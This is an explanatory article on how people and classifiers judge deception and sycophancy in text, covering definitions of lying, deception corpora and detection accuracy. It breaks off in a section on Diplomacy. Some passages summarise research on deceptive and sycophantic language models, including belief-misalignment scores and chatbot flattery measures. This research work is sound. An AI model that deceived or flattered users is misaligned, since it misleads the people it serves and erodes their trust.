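# How readers judge deceptive and sycophantic intent in text, and how often they are right

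## What is being judged when a message is called deceptive or sycophantic?

Readers judge the intent behind a message when they use its words, and whatever they know of its setting, to decide what its author believed and was trying to do. People do this routinely with reviews, references and emails from colleagues, and researchers also pay people to do it in bulk. These readers mark messages as deceptive, flattering, polite or confident. Linguists and computer scientists then use the labels to study language, to train classifiers (programs that sort new texts into the same categories) and to test language models, the systems behind chatbots. Several of these labels are guesses about the person who wrote the text, although they look like descriptions of the text itself.

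Suppose Maya has drawn up a plan for a bakery, and her friend Tom reads it and writes back, "Your plan is excellent and I am sure it will work." Someone labeling this message could be asking whether it is true, what Tom believes, what he wants Maya to believe, how she interprets the message, or what she believes afterwards. In the simplest case, the five answers agree. The plan is sound, Tom thinks so and wants Maya to think so, she takes him to be sincere, and she ends up believing that it will work.

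Suppose instead that the plan has a flaw neither of them has noticed. The message is now false and Maya believes it, but Tom has only made an honest mistake.

Tom can lie even when what he says is true. This happens if the plan is sound but he expects the bakery to fail, and he writes the message anyway so that Maya will believe in her plan and be happy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example from a story by Sartre. A prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be there.

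Tom's aim can change too. Suppose he correctly thinks the plan is sound and tells Maya so, hoping she will conclude that he means to invest, when he doesn't. Everything he writes is true and sincere, but he is still trying to mislead her. Philosophers call this a palter. In the encyclopedia's example, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She truthfully answers that the ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him the night before.

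Tom may be sincere and right, and Maya may still read the message as flattery because she remembers him praising her last three ideas in the same words. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychological work suggesting that people tend to hear praise as flattery when it seems inflated for what they did. Her reading therefore depends partly on how much praise she thinks the plan deserved, and Tom may disagree with her about that. She can also be certain that Tom means the praise and still not believe it, because she thinks he knows nothing about bakeries.

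People do sometimes argue deceptively for true statements and sincerely for false ones. For *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?*, Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024) asked German speakers to write short texts convincing a reader of a given statement, and only afterwards asked whether the writers believed it. They counted a text as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement. One participant argued that camels store fat in their humps, which is true, but reported firmly disbelieving it. Another argued that a worm cut in two becomes two worms, which is false, and leaned towards believing it. Of 1,031 texts, 217 were deceptive arguments for true statements and 229 were sincere arguments for false ones. Judging deception by fact-checking the statements would therefore have given the wrong answer for about 43% of the texts. The researchers deliberately chose statements on which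 opinion is split, so that figure is not an estimate for everyday writing.

### Lying and deceiving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. By this definition, a statement can be a lie even if it is true or nobody believes it. A girl who says she got no homework, when she did, has lied even if her listener knows she got some.

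To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to believe something false. A person can do this by lying, but also by leaving something out, by paltering (misleading with true statements), or by packing a bag for show so that a thief thinks the house will be empty. Unlike lying, deceiving requires that the other person end up with the false belief. If Tom lies to Maya and she doesn't believe him, he hasn't deceived her.

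Collections of labelled text tend to use "deceptive" more loosely than their own definitions allow. *A Tangled Web*, by Salvetti, Lowe and Martin, describes a collection of truthful and deceptive product reviews and adopts the success definition almost word for word. But a review in the collection is labelled deceptive if its writer set out to deceive, whether or not any reader was fooled.

Philosophers also disagree about what counts as lying. On the traditional definition, a liar must believe the statement is false, but some philosophers think it is enough that the speaker does not believe it is true. Velutharambath and colleagues in effect use this broader definition, since they put writers who marked the midpoint of the five-point belief scale in the deceptive group. Other philosophers think lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. Their standard example is a frightened witness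 who gives false testimony and expects nobody to believe it, but who they say has still lied.

### Does deception need an intent?

The dispute that matters most for labelling is whether deception requires intent. The Oxford English Dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false, without mentioning intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, taken literally, this means a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives people. A woman would also deceive her friend if she announced a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and the friend thought of C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers accept that deceiving can be inadvertent, but many require intent and use "mislead" for the wider class that includes accidents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) also presents the intentional reading as a standard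 view.

Much research on AI instead defines deception by its effects. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts a system's behaviour as deceptive if it leads a receiver to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system, regardless of what happens inside the system. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measure the effect on beliefs with a score called belief misalignment, which is based on the distance between a listener's beliefs and the facts. In one of their settings, a seller describes a house to a buyer. The researchers measure the gap between the buyer's belief and the truth for each feature of the house and add up the gaps. The score is the total after the conversation minus the total before it, divided by the number of times the seller spoke.

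Judging a seller's message by whether it misleads the buyer doesn't require knowing what the seller was thinking. This is useful because a buyer misled by accident is no better off than one misled on purpose, and because it is hard to say what a language model believes at all, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains.

A definition by effect ignores whether Tom meant to mislead Maya. If she ends up equally convinced, his honest mistake raises the score as much as a lie would. His lie about a plan that happened to be sound moves her towards the facts, so it counts as an improvement. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises a related objection. A language model might repeat a common misconception because its training made those words likely, or it might favour a false statement because it misleads. A definition by effect treats these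 cases alike, which may be fine for classifying risks but is too coarse to explain why the model misled anyone.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes a halfway position, using a definition of intent from Ward and colleagues that does not require access to private thoughts. The test is what the agent would have done if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway. If Maya had been certain to believe in her plan whatever Tom wrote, would he still have praised it? If not, her belief was his reason for writing, and he caused it intentionally. The woman announcing the Lewis talk would have announced it regardless, so she did not intend the misunderstanding.

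This test seems to distinguish accidental effects from intended ones. But an honest Tom would also pass, since he too wrote to convince her, so one still has to find out whether he believed what he wrote. The test also depends on what would have happened in a situation that never occurred. An experimenter can perhaps rerun a program under changed conditions, but can't rerun Tom's decision to send the email.

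### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreement or praise given to please the recipient rather than because the author's own assessment supports it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to the Greek for revealing figs, a term applied to Athenians who brought false accusations for personal advantage. The word still implies calculated insincerity. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) collected definitions from five popular dictionaries, and two of them state outright that the praise is not sincere.

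So sycophancy depends on a private assessment, much as a lie depends on a private belief, but it need not involve lying. Tom can flatter Maya by praising the one good page of her plan and not mentioning the rest, or by agreeing with her on a question he has never formed a view on. If they both know that he always talks like this, he may not even deceive her.

Studies of chatbots mostly measure something visible instead of the author's private assessment, and what they measure varies. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers have measured agreement with false claims, endorsement of a user's conduct in a personal conflict, support for the user's existing political views, and failure to question how the user frames a situation. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) describes sycophantic agreement as echoing a user's claim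 (that 18 − 12 = 5, say) when it contradicts the answer the model would otherwise have produced. That comparison is probably as close as a study of a chatbot can get to the author's own assessment. The same paper does not try to distinguish genuine praise from sycophantic praise.

Vennemeyer and colleagues judge praise by estimating how much a response contains, P, and how much the occasion warrants, W. W rises with how far the quality of a person's contribution exceeds what one would expect from them. Sycophantic praise is the excess, max(0, P − W). For example, an enthusiastic response to a correct answer on a simple sum is warranted for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer.

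It is a sensible measure of over-praise, but it raises the same problem as the honest mistake and the true lie. If Tom honestly thinks a poor plan is brilliant, his message counts as sycophantic. If he privately despises a good plan but gives it the praise it deserves to stay in Maya's favor, his message does not count.

Two dictionaries define sycophancy by insincerity, but the scale that Rehani and colleagues built to measure it in chatbots has no question about sincerity. Their participants read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on a list of statements. The first list included statements about how authentic the chatbot seemed, but the researchers removed them because they gave erratic statistical results and related inconsistently to the rest. The remaining eight statements concern things like supporting the user's viewpoint, excessive flattery and seeming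 eager to please. The omission may not mean much, because it is unclear what sincerity in a chatbot would be.

### Why politeness and confidence are different

Politeness lies largely in how a message comes across to people who share the conventions. If ten competent readers find a message rude, their agreement comes close to making it rude, even if its author meant well. Whether a message is a lie depends on what its author believed, and ten readers can only guess at that because none of them can see it.

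Two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show that some polite falsehoods are lies and others are not. A servant tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home", expecting him to understand that she would rather not see him. On the traditional definition, the servant has not lied. A husband who thinks his wife's new dress is ugly tells her that it looks good on her and wants her to believe it, so he has told a white lie. A reader could tell from the words alone that both men are being polite, but would need to know what each expected his listener to believe to say which of them lied.

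Confidence can mean how sure a message sounds or how sure its writer is. Tom's sentence "I am sure it will work" sounds confident, and readers are the right people to judge that, but whether he is sure is a fact about him. The sentence makes a claim about his state of mind as well as about the bakery, so if he has doubts, it can be a lie even if the bakery thrives.

### Who supplies the label

An *author label* comes from the writer, who reports their own belief or intent. A *recipient label* comes from the person the message was addressed to, who reports how they took it. A *third-party label* comes from someone outside the exchange, usually a paid crowd annotator.

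Only Tom can report what he believed and what he wanted, which is why Salvetti and colleagues had writers label their own reviews instead of sending them to annotators. They concede that these labels depend on the writers' cooperation, since nobody else can observe deception directly. Maya knows best how she took the message, and she knows things no outsider does, such as how Tom responded to her earlier ideas, but she can only give an impression of his intent. A crowd annotator has the text and perhaps a line of context, and reports how the message strikes someone with no stake in the bakery.

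Crowd annotators' labels are cheap to collect and therefore common, but some AI research lacks even these. Batzner and colleagues found that none of the studies of chatbot sycophancy they reviewed explicitly measured how people perceive it. They suggest that such studies use the terms "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" instead of "sycophancy".

### Scoring the judges

To find out whether readers are right, one compares their labels with the ground truth, meaning the best available record of the thing in question. For lies that is usually an author label. Four scores recur:

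- **Recall** = lies flagged ÷ all lies. It answers how many of the real lies a reader catches.
- **Precision** = lies flagged ÷ all messages flagged. It answers how often the reader is right when crying "lie".
- **False alarm rate** = truthful messages flagged ÷ all truthful messages. It answers how often an honest author gets accused.
- **F1** = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It answers whether the reader does well on precision and recall together, since a low value on either drags it down.

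Suppose that 50 of 1,000 messages are lies, and a reader flags 60 messages, 20 of them correctly. Recall is 40%, precision is 33%, the false alarm rate is about 4%, and F1 is about 0.36. The reader labels 93% of the messages correctly, which is less than the 95% they would get by flagging none.

Often no ground truth exists, and researchers can only compare annotators with one another. The usual tool is a score corrected for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha:

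- **Alpha** = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement). It answers how much better the annotators agree than they would if their labels had fallen at random, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

That formula uses no information about the author, so annotators who share the same mistaken idea of how liars write could score a perfect 1. The correction for chance matters most when a label is rare. If two annotators each call 10 of 100 messages deceptive, and only 4 of those messages are the same, they agree on 88 messages and disagree on 12. Shuffling the labels at random would produce about 18 disagreements, so alpha is about 0.34.

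## How are collections of truthful and deceptive text made, and can their labels be trusted?

To calculate recall, precision and the false alarm rate, researchers need to know which messages are lies. They can't rely on annotators for this, because annotators' judgement is what is being tested, and experiments have mostly found it close to guessing. So researchers try to establish who is lying before anyone reads the text. Some pay people to write lies, and some reward lies that succeed. Others take texts from games in which certain players have to deceive, or ask writers what they believe. A "deceptive" label means something slightly different with each method.

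### Lies written to order

The best-known collection is a set of hotel reviews from Ott and colleagues (2011). Gokhman, Hancock and colleagues (2012) describe how it was made in *In Search of a Gold Standard in Studies of Deception*. The researchers took 400 five-star reviews of the 20 most popular hotels in Chicago from a travel website and treated them as truthful. They then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to write 400 fake reviews of the same hotels. Each worker had to imagine working in a hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a positive, realistic review that seemed to come from a customer. Workers who didn't know the hotel could look at its website. The researchers ran trial batches of ten until the workers had no more technical complaints, then collected one review per worker and checked for plagiarism. A classifier trained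 on the 800 reviews told the two kinds apart about 90% of the time. The team later added another 800 reviews, all negative.

This collection labels a review "deceptive" if a worker was paid to invent it and "truthful" if someone posted it on the website. Nobody asked the workers what they thought of the hotels, and many probably had no opinion because they had never stayed there. The researchers chose popular hotels because earlier work suggested they attract fewer fakes, but some of the 400 reviews labeled "truthful" could still be fake.

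Gokhman and colleagues defend the method mainly by pointing out problems with the alternatives. People who keep diaries of their lies forget the wording. People can go back over a recorded conversation and mark their own lies, but the researcher has to trust them, and a hotel owner is unlikely to admit to posting fake reviews. Some experimenters tempt students to cheat on a quiz and then ask whether they cheated. This produces real lies with an objective record, but only a tiny fraction of students both cheat and deny it. Other researchers assume that duplicated reviews are fake, but people can duplicate a review by accident, and the original may be honest.

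Gokhman and colleagues defend paying online workers to write fake reviews on the grounds that businesses commission real ones in much the same way. Three of the five authors had also worked on Ott's collection, so they are defending their own method. The argument is a good one for fake reviews, but the workers had permission to lie, and Gokhman and colleagues concede that the workers may have been play-acting. They warn against telling workers beforehand that the review will never appear online, because this would make the lie feel even more permitted.

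### Different writers on each side

Salvetti and colleagues pointed out that Ott's truthful and deceptive reviews also come from different people. Guests of popular Chicago hotels wrote the truthful reviews to share a good stay, while online workers wrote the deceptive ones for a dollar. A classifier could separate the two by picking up on the writers' income, motive or knowledge of the hotel, without detecting deception. These factors are confounds, meaning that they vary with the label and could explain the result.

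For the Boulder Lies and Truth Corpus, the same workers wrote both truthful and deceptive reviews. Each worker honestly reviewed a hotel or appliance they knew, then wrote a second review of it expressing the opposite opinion. In a pilot, the researchers had asked only for a positive review of a disliked hotel, and they suspected that workers were saving effort by describing a hotel they liked. Collecting the honest review first was meant to prevent this. Other workers invented reviews of the same hotels and appliances without knowing them. After filtering, the corpus held 451 truthful reviews, 439 lies and 602 fabrications.

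The researchers then trained classifiers that only counted words. These reached 88% accuracy on Ott's reviews, but 67% at telling truthful hotel reviews from fabricated ones in the new corpus. At telling truths from lies, one version scored 51% and another 43%, where guessing would give 50%. The 43% may be below chance because a lie shares its hotel's name and details with the truthful review of that hotel, so a classifier trained on the truthful one will tend to label the lie truthful too.

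This is good evidence that much of the 88% came from differences between the writers, but weaker evidence that the new labels are right. Human judges also scored 51% at telling truths from lies. Salvetti and colleagues count this in the corpus's favour because people are known to be bad at the task, but judges would also score about 50% if the reviews were labelled at random.

### Lies that pay when they work

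Workers paid a dollar per review have little reason to care whether their reviews fool anyone. To give writers a reason, Barsever, Steyvers and Neftci (2022), in *Building and benchmarking the motivated deception corpus*, had 177 students play Two Truths and a Lie online for money. In each of ten rounds, a player got a topic such as family or exams and wrote two true stories and a false one, with two minutes for each. Another player saw the three in random order and guessed which was false. The guesser earned a dollar if correct, and the writer earned it if not. The researchers removed 17 players who seemed to be acting in bad faith, leaving 1,572 lies and 3,144 true stories of about 30 words each.

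Guessers found the lie 35.7% of the time, against 33.3% for picking at random. A classifier built on the language model BERT had scored 93.6% on Ott's reviews, but it scored only 53.9% on these stories when truths and lies were equally common. Its accuracy rose to about 80% when it could compare a story with a true one that the same player had written in the same round, but dropped to 56% when the true story came from a different round or player. The cues to lying were apparently specific to each set of stories.

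The labels depend on the players' own word, and the reward gave players no incentive to be honest. A player who invented all three stories would have been harder to beat than one who followed the rules. The researchers caught some players whose "true" stories contradicted each other, but they would have missed a careful cheat. They believe most players were sincere, and players knew they could lose their payment if they failed a check.

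Barsever and colleagues also argue that their texts resemble natural deception more than Ott's do. The texts are statistically closer to LIAR, a collection of statements by public figures, and a classifier trained on texts from the game did better on LIAR than one trained on Ott's reviews (53.6% against 47.2%). But LIAR's labels are fact-checkers' verdicts, so a wrong figure counts as false even if a politician repeats it in good faith. Similarity to LIAR is therefore poor evidence that the texts resemble lies.

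### Lies inferred from a role

In the party game Mafia, a few players secretly belong to a group that has to pass for innocent while it eliminates everyone else. De Ruiter and Kachergis (2018) collected more than 700 games from Mafiascum, an internet forum where people play in writing. *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) merges this collection with 13 others in English. Each Mafiascum document contains everything one player wrote in one game, about 4,700 words and punctuation marks on average, and is labeled truthful or deceptive based on the player's role.

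The game assigns roles at random, so the same sorts of people end up on both sides, and the players have their own reasons to deceive. The labels also don't depend on self-reports. But they describe a player's role, not whether any particular sentence is deceptive. A mafia player who says he has to leave for dinner is probably telling the truth, and an innocent player may bluff. In a document this long, the lies could be a small part of the text. Peskov and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in another game, Diplomacy, by having both the sender and the receiver label each message.

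### Labels from what the author believes

The DeFaBel corpus is the collection in which German speakers argued for statements about camels and worms and then reported what they believed. Velutharambath and colleagues designed it so that deception and factual error could vary separately, which required statements that people disagree about. They started with 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions, and asked 151 people how far they believed each answer on a five-point scale. They then scored each statement by how lopsided the answers were:

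- **Lopsidedness** = 0.8 × (share at one end of the scale − share at the other) + 0.2 × (the same difference, with the milder answers included). A score near 0 means that the two camps balance.

The researchers kept the 30 statements with the most varied answers. Participants in the main study got instructions such as "Convince me that eating watermelon seeds will cause indigestion". They were promised a bonus for convincing arguments, but everyone received it. Of the 1,031 texts, 643 turned out to be deceptive and 388 sincere.

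Nobody told DeFaBel's participants to lie, so they had less reason than Ott's workers to act like liars. But someone who argues for an assigned position isn't necessarily deceiving anyone. In a debating club, for example, the audience knows that the speakers were assigned their positions. The DeFaBel label records a mismatch between belief and argument, and one has to infer the intent to mislead from the instruction to convince.

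Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024), in *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?*, tested whether anything in the wording went with the label. They measured 128 cues, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability, sentiment and categories of words, and correlated each with the label:

- **Point-biserial correlation** ≈ (mean in deceptive texts − mean in truthful texts) ÷ standard deviation × √(share deceptive × share truthful). It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation.

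None of the 128 correlations was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Without the correction, 13 were significant, ranging from −0.095 to 0.068, while chance alone would produce six or seven. The strongest, −0.095, means that the deceptive and truthful averages differ by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. With this many texts and tests, a correlation had to reach roughly 0.11 to be significant, so the researchers could have missed faint cues but probably not strong ones.

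Classifiers did no better than calling every text deceptive, which would have been right for 65% of the 754 texts used for development. Two classifiers that used the cues scored 59%, and a German version of BERT reached 65% by calling almost everything deceptive.

### Asking before and after

One possible explanation is that some labels were wrong. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people who argue against their own beliefs feel uncomfortable, and may relieve this by changing their minds. Suppose a participant thinks a worm dies when cut in two, but argues that it becomes two worms. If she has half persuaded herself by the time the researchers ask what she believes, they will label her text sincere, although she didn't believe it when she wrote it.

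Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, therefore asked participants what they believed both before and after writing. The researchers also wrote a true and a false version of each of the 30 statements, such as "camels store fat in their humps" and "camels store water in their humps". Each participant saw five of these pairs and chose the one statement they believed most strongly. Participants then confirmed that they believed it and explained why, because people who commit to a view are less likely to change it. Next, they wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite, in random order. The researchers again promised a bonus for convincing arguments, and told participants that the texts would appear in a public forum, to raise the stakes.

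The researchers ran the study in German, then repeated it in English with translated materials and participants in the United Kingdom. They removed nonsense, repeat entries and texts that seemed machine-generated, though they may have missed some. This left 968 German and 804 English texts. Half the texts in each language were deceptive.

The new design gives a firmer record of what each person believed, and because everyone wrote one text of each kind, the labels don't just reflect differences between writers. But participants now knew they were arguing against a belief they had just stated, and they did so on the researchers' instructions. This brings back some of the permission to lie that Gokhman and colleagues worried about.

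The results barely changed, and no cue correlated significantly with deception in either language. For comparison, the researchers ran the same tests on four other English collections. Two consist of true and false opinions on subjects like abortion, one of single true or false sentences on any topic, and one of true and false plans for the coming week. Some cues correlated significantly with deception in these, but weakly and inconsistently. A score for how "authentic" a text sounds correlated with truth in the opinion collections and with deception in the other two.

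The researchers also trained classifiers and tested them on topics that weren't in the training data. They averaged the F1 scores for deceptive and truthful texts, a measure on which random guessing gets about 0.5. The classifiers scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on DecOp, a collection of opinions compiled by Capuozzo and colleagues (2020), but stayed close to 0.5 on the new DeFaBel texts and fell below random guessing on the original DeFaBel texts.

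Language models did little better at judging the texts. With a simple prompt, they labeled most DeFaBel texts truthful, even though they were instructed that intention mattered more than accuracy. One participant who believed that camels store water argued that they store fat, and the model Mistral labeled the author honest because the information was correct. Prompting smaller models to reason step by step led them to label more texts deceptive but didn't make them much more accurate. Larger models, including GPT-4o, did not do substantially better. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

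### Moving a classifier to another collection

If liars wrote differently from honest people in some general way, a classifier trained on one collection should work on others. Velutharambath and Klinger tested this by training RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on each of their 14 collections and testing it on all of them. For most collections, the classifier trained on the same collection did best. Classifiers transferred better between similar collections. Training on Ott's reviews and testing on Boulder's gave an F1 of 0.76 for the deceptive label, and the reverse gave 0.66.

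Those two scores are less encouraging than they look. By Salvetti and colleagues' count, about 70% of the Boulder reviews are deceptive, so calling every review deceptive would score 0.82. On Ott's balanced collection, it would score 0.67. (A table in *UNIDECOR* has Boulder's truthful and deceptive counts the other way round. If the labels were also swapped in the experiment, the 0.76 would need a different reading.)

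The opposite problem arose with Mafiascum and Diplomacy, where F1 was 0 but accuracy was 77% and 95%. Those accuracies match the shares of truthful texts in the two collections, so the classifiers had evidently learned to label every text truthful. Velutharambath and Klinger attribute this to the rarity of lies in Diplomacy and the length of the documents in Mafiascum. The F1 scores therefore don't show whether players' lies leave traces in the text.

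The cues did not transfer between collections either. Use of the word "I" correlated with deception in Ott's hotel reviews (0.33) but with truth in a collection of Amazon book reviews (0.39).

### No signal, or different labels?

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger suspect that text carries no general signal of deception, and that earlier classifiers succeeded by relying on quirks of particular collections. They suggest that people use the same techniques to argue persuasively whether or not they believe what they are arguing. Alternatively, the collections may label different things, in which case there is no particular reason to expect a classifier trained to recognise commissioned hotel reviews to also recognise a mafia player in the game Mafia.

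Failure to transfer fits both readings, so it can't decide between them. It is more useful to compare how the collections were made with how well classifiers do within each one:

| Collection | Same people wrote both kinds? | Deceptive writers asked to convince? | Result within the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ott's hotel reviews | No | Yes | 88–94% accuracy |
| Boulder, truths and fabrications (hotels) | No | Yes | 67% accuracy |
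| Boulder, truths and lies | Yes | Yes | 43–51% accuracy |
| Motivated Deception Corpus | Yes | Yes | 54% accuracy |
| DeFaBel, second version | Yes | Yes | F1 about 0.5 |
| DecOp | Yes | No | F1 about 0.8 |

Classifiers did little better than guessing when the same people wrote both the truthful and the deceptive texts and were trying to convince someone. This supports the first reading, at least for short texts with little at stake. People lying to a court or an employer might write differently, and researchers have few such texts to study.

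In DecOp, the same people wrote both the truthful and the deceptive opinions, and classifiers still did well on topics they had not seen. The truthful opinions tended to be longer. Velutharambath and colleagues would probably count this as a quirk of the collection, but it could also be a real effect of insincerity, if people have less to say for a view they don't hold and aren't asked to make it persuasive. Classifiers also transferred comparatively well between DecOp and the other opinion collection, which used a similar method and overlapping topics.

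The evidence seems to fit better with signals that depend on the task and mostly disappear when writers work at being convincing than with no signal at all. Differences in what the label means across datasets explain much of the classifiers' failure to transfer, but they can't explain why classifiers fail within DeFaBel, where the label means the same thing throughout.

The same differences matter when people are the judges. Ott's human judges often did no better than chance, but they were asked to tell commissioned reviews from posted ones. Their results don't show whether they could have spotted a guest lying about a bad stay, which the lies in the Boulder corpus test more directly.

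## How often do readers recognise a written lie?

In experiments, people who try to tell lies from truths are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which combined 206 published and unpublished reports in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical study, 41 people, mostly students, each judged 16 short statements from 16 different speakers. In nearly all the studies, half the statements were lies. The judges recognised 61% of the truths but only 48% of the lies, and they called 57% of the statements truthful.

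Results varied fairly little from study to study. The best group of judges got 73% right and the worst 31%, but small samples account for nearly half of the variation. Groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths, which suggests they were mostly more suspicious rather than better at telling the two apart.

Most of these judges watched or listened to a speaker. In the few experiments that compared media, people reading a transcript did better than people watching silent video, and about as well as people who could hear the speaker. So the low accuracy isn't specific to reading. But a transcript is a record of speech, and people who write a message can take time to prepare it. In experiments that varied preparation time, judges found prepared lies slightly harder to tell from truths than unprepared ones.

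### Three students and 160 hotel reviews

In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) tested whether readers could recognise fake hotel reviews. They first hired judges on Mechanical Turk, but some seemed to choose answers at random to finish faster. They then asked three student volunteers to judge 160 of the reviews, half of which were commissioned fakes.

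| Who flags a review | Accuracy | Fakes flagged (recall) | Genuine reviews flagged (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 62% | 36% | 13% |
| Judge 2 | 57% | 19% | 5% |
| Judge 3 | 53% | 36% | 30% |
| At least two of the three | 58% | 24% | 8% |
| Any of the three | 61% | 61% | 40% |

Only Judge 1 did significantly better than chance. The students also disagreed about which reviews were fake, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement similar to alpha) of 0.11.

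In the bottom row, a review counts as fake if any of the three students flagged it. This rule caught 61% of the fakes but also flagged 40% of the genuine reviews, and accuracy was no better than Judge 1's alone. When Ott and colleagues told judges in advance how many reviews were fake, the judges became less trusting but hardly more accurate.

People judged the negative reviews that the team added later about as accurately as the positive ones. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) gives their accuracy as 61% on the negative reviews and an average of 57% on the positive ones. Both are slightly above the 51% that judges managed on truths and lies in the Boulder corpus.

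### Why readers lean towards belief

All three of Ott's students called more reviews truthful than deceptive, although the two kinds were equally common. Levine (2014), a communication researcher, defines this truth bias as a tendency to believe or presume that other people are honest, whether or not they are. His explanation, truth-default theory, is that people normally don't consider the possibility of a lie unless something prompts them to, such as a contradiction or an obvious motive to lie.

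Experiments may overstate how often people notice lies unprompted, because asking participants "Is this a lie?" prompts them to consider the possibility. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) gives the example of research assistants who pose as fellow participants in psychology experiments. The real participants almost never suspect them, so their accuracy at detecting this lie is close to zero rather than 54%.

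Presuming honesty is sensible if most messages are honest. *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims, cites research suggesting that most people tell the truth most of the time. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are lies, and a reader performs like the average judge in Bond and DePaulo's studies. The reader will catch 24 of the lies but also flag 367 honest messages, so 94% of their accusations will be wrong. A reader who believes every message will miss all 50 lies but make no false accusations.

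Whether a reader is better off being trusting or suspicious depends on how much harm a missed lie does. A person sorting holiday photos from friends can safely believe everything, but a bank clerk checking payment requests probably can't. Levine also thinks trust is useful where honesty is the norm and being fooled does little harm, and that suspicion helps where deception is common or damaging.

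The share of lies also affects how accurate a reader appears to be, which Levine and his colleague Hee Sun Park turned into a simple model:

- **Overall accuracy** = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies).

With the average judge's rates of 61% and 48%, overall accuracy is 54% when half the messages are lies, 61% when 5% are, and 48% when 95% are. The reader's ability is the same in each case. The 54% from laboratory studies therefore can't be carried over to an inbox or a review site without knowing how many of the messages there are lies. (The calculation also assumes that readers don't become more or less suspicious as lies become more common, and they may well do so.)

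Warning people about deception doesn't improve their overall accuracy. According to Levine, suspicious judges catch more lies but believe fewer truths, and the two effects cancel out in experiments with equal numbers of lies and truths. Where lies are rare, suspicious judges would lose more accuracy on truths than they gained on lies.

Some researchers dispute that people believe messages by default. *Lie–truth judgments*, by Levine and Street, compares truth-default theory with a rival, the adaptive lie detector account. On this account, people make the best guess they can from the information they have, combining prior expectations with new evidence as in Bayesian reasoning. A reader who finds no useful clues in a message would then call it honest because most messages are. The two theories predict much of the same behaviour, so evidence of a truth bias isn't enough to show which is right.

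Bond and DePaulo offer a more social explanation. They argue that people treat their own lies as minor and practical but see other people's as serious moral failings. Calling a statement a lie means calling its author a liar, and people are reluctant to do that. This probably explains some of the bias between acquaintances. It seems less likely to explain why three students hesitated to accuse anonymous hotel reviewers they would never meet.

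Levine also thinks laboratory studies deprive people of the methods they normally use to catch liars. Outside the laboratory, people can check a claim, ask someone else, or consider what the author stands to gain. Ott's students could do little of this, and Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judge already knew the speaker. Testing whether such knowledge helps requires readers who are dealing with the author themselves.

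### Lies between allies in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for territory. They start with roughly equal forces, so nobody can win without allies. Players negotiate in private and often betray an ally once the alliance stops being useful.

Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, recorded 12 online games containing 17,289 messages. Players wrote to each other through a bot on the chat platform Discord. The bot held each message until its sender had marked it as true or as a lie, and the receiver then marked whether they thought it was a lie. Players gave both labels during play, and most messages have both.

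The researchers gave players a definition of lying close to the traditional one and asked them to mark a message as a lie if it mixed lies with truths. Senders marked about 5% of all messages as lies.

Two labels with two values each give four possible outcomes, and Peskov and colleagues name and illustrate each one:

- **Straightforward** (true, and believed). A player says hello and suggests that the two of them could probably come to an arrangement.
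- **Deceived** (a lie, but believed). A player thanks "a terrific ally" for doing more than was necessary, and says that this feels like a long-term partnership.
- **Cassandra** (true, but not believed). A player promises not to message anyone else until the two of them have a plan. The name comes from the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed.
- **Caught** (a lie, and not believed). A player claims to have "sincerely wanted to work something out" last turn, but to have taken the other's silence as a bad sign.

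The lies could be elaborate. In one game, the player running Italy grew so strong that the other four survivors joined forces against it. Italy privately promised each of them that the game would end in a five-way draw. The four marked these promises as true, and Italy then attacked and eliminated Austria. Senders in that game marked 8% of messages as lies, while receivers suspected only 3%, and few of those were lies.

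### What the players caught

Peskov and colleagues set aside two of the 12 games to test classifiers and analysed 2,475 messages from them. Receivers recognised 42 of the 207 lies in these messages, or 20.3%.

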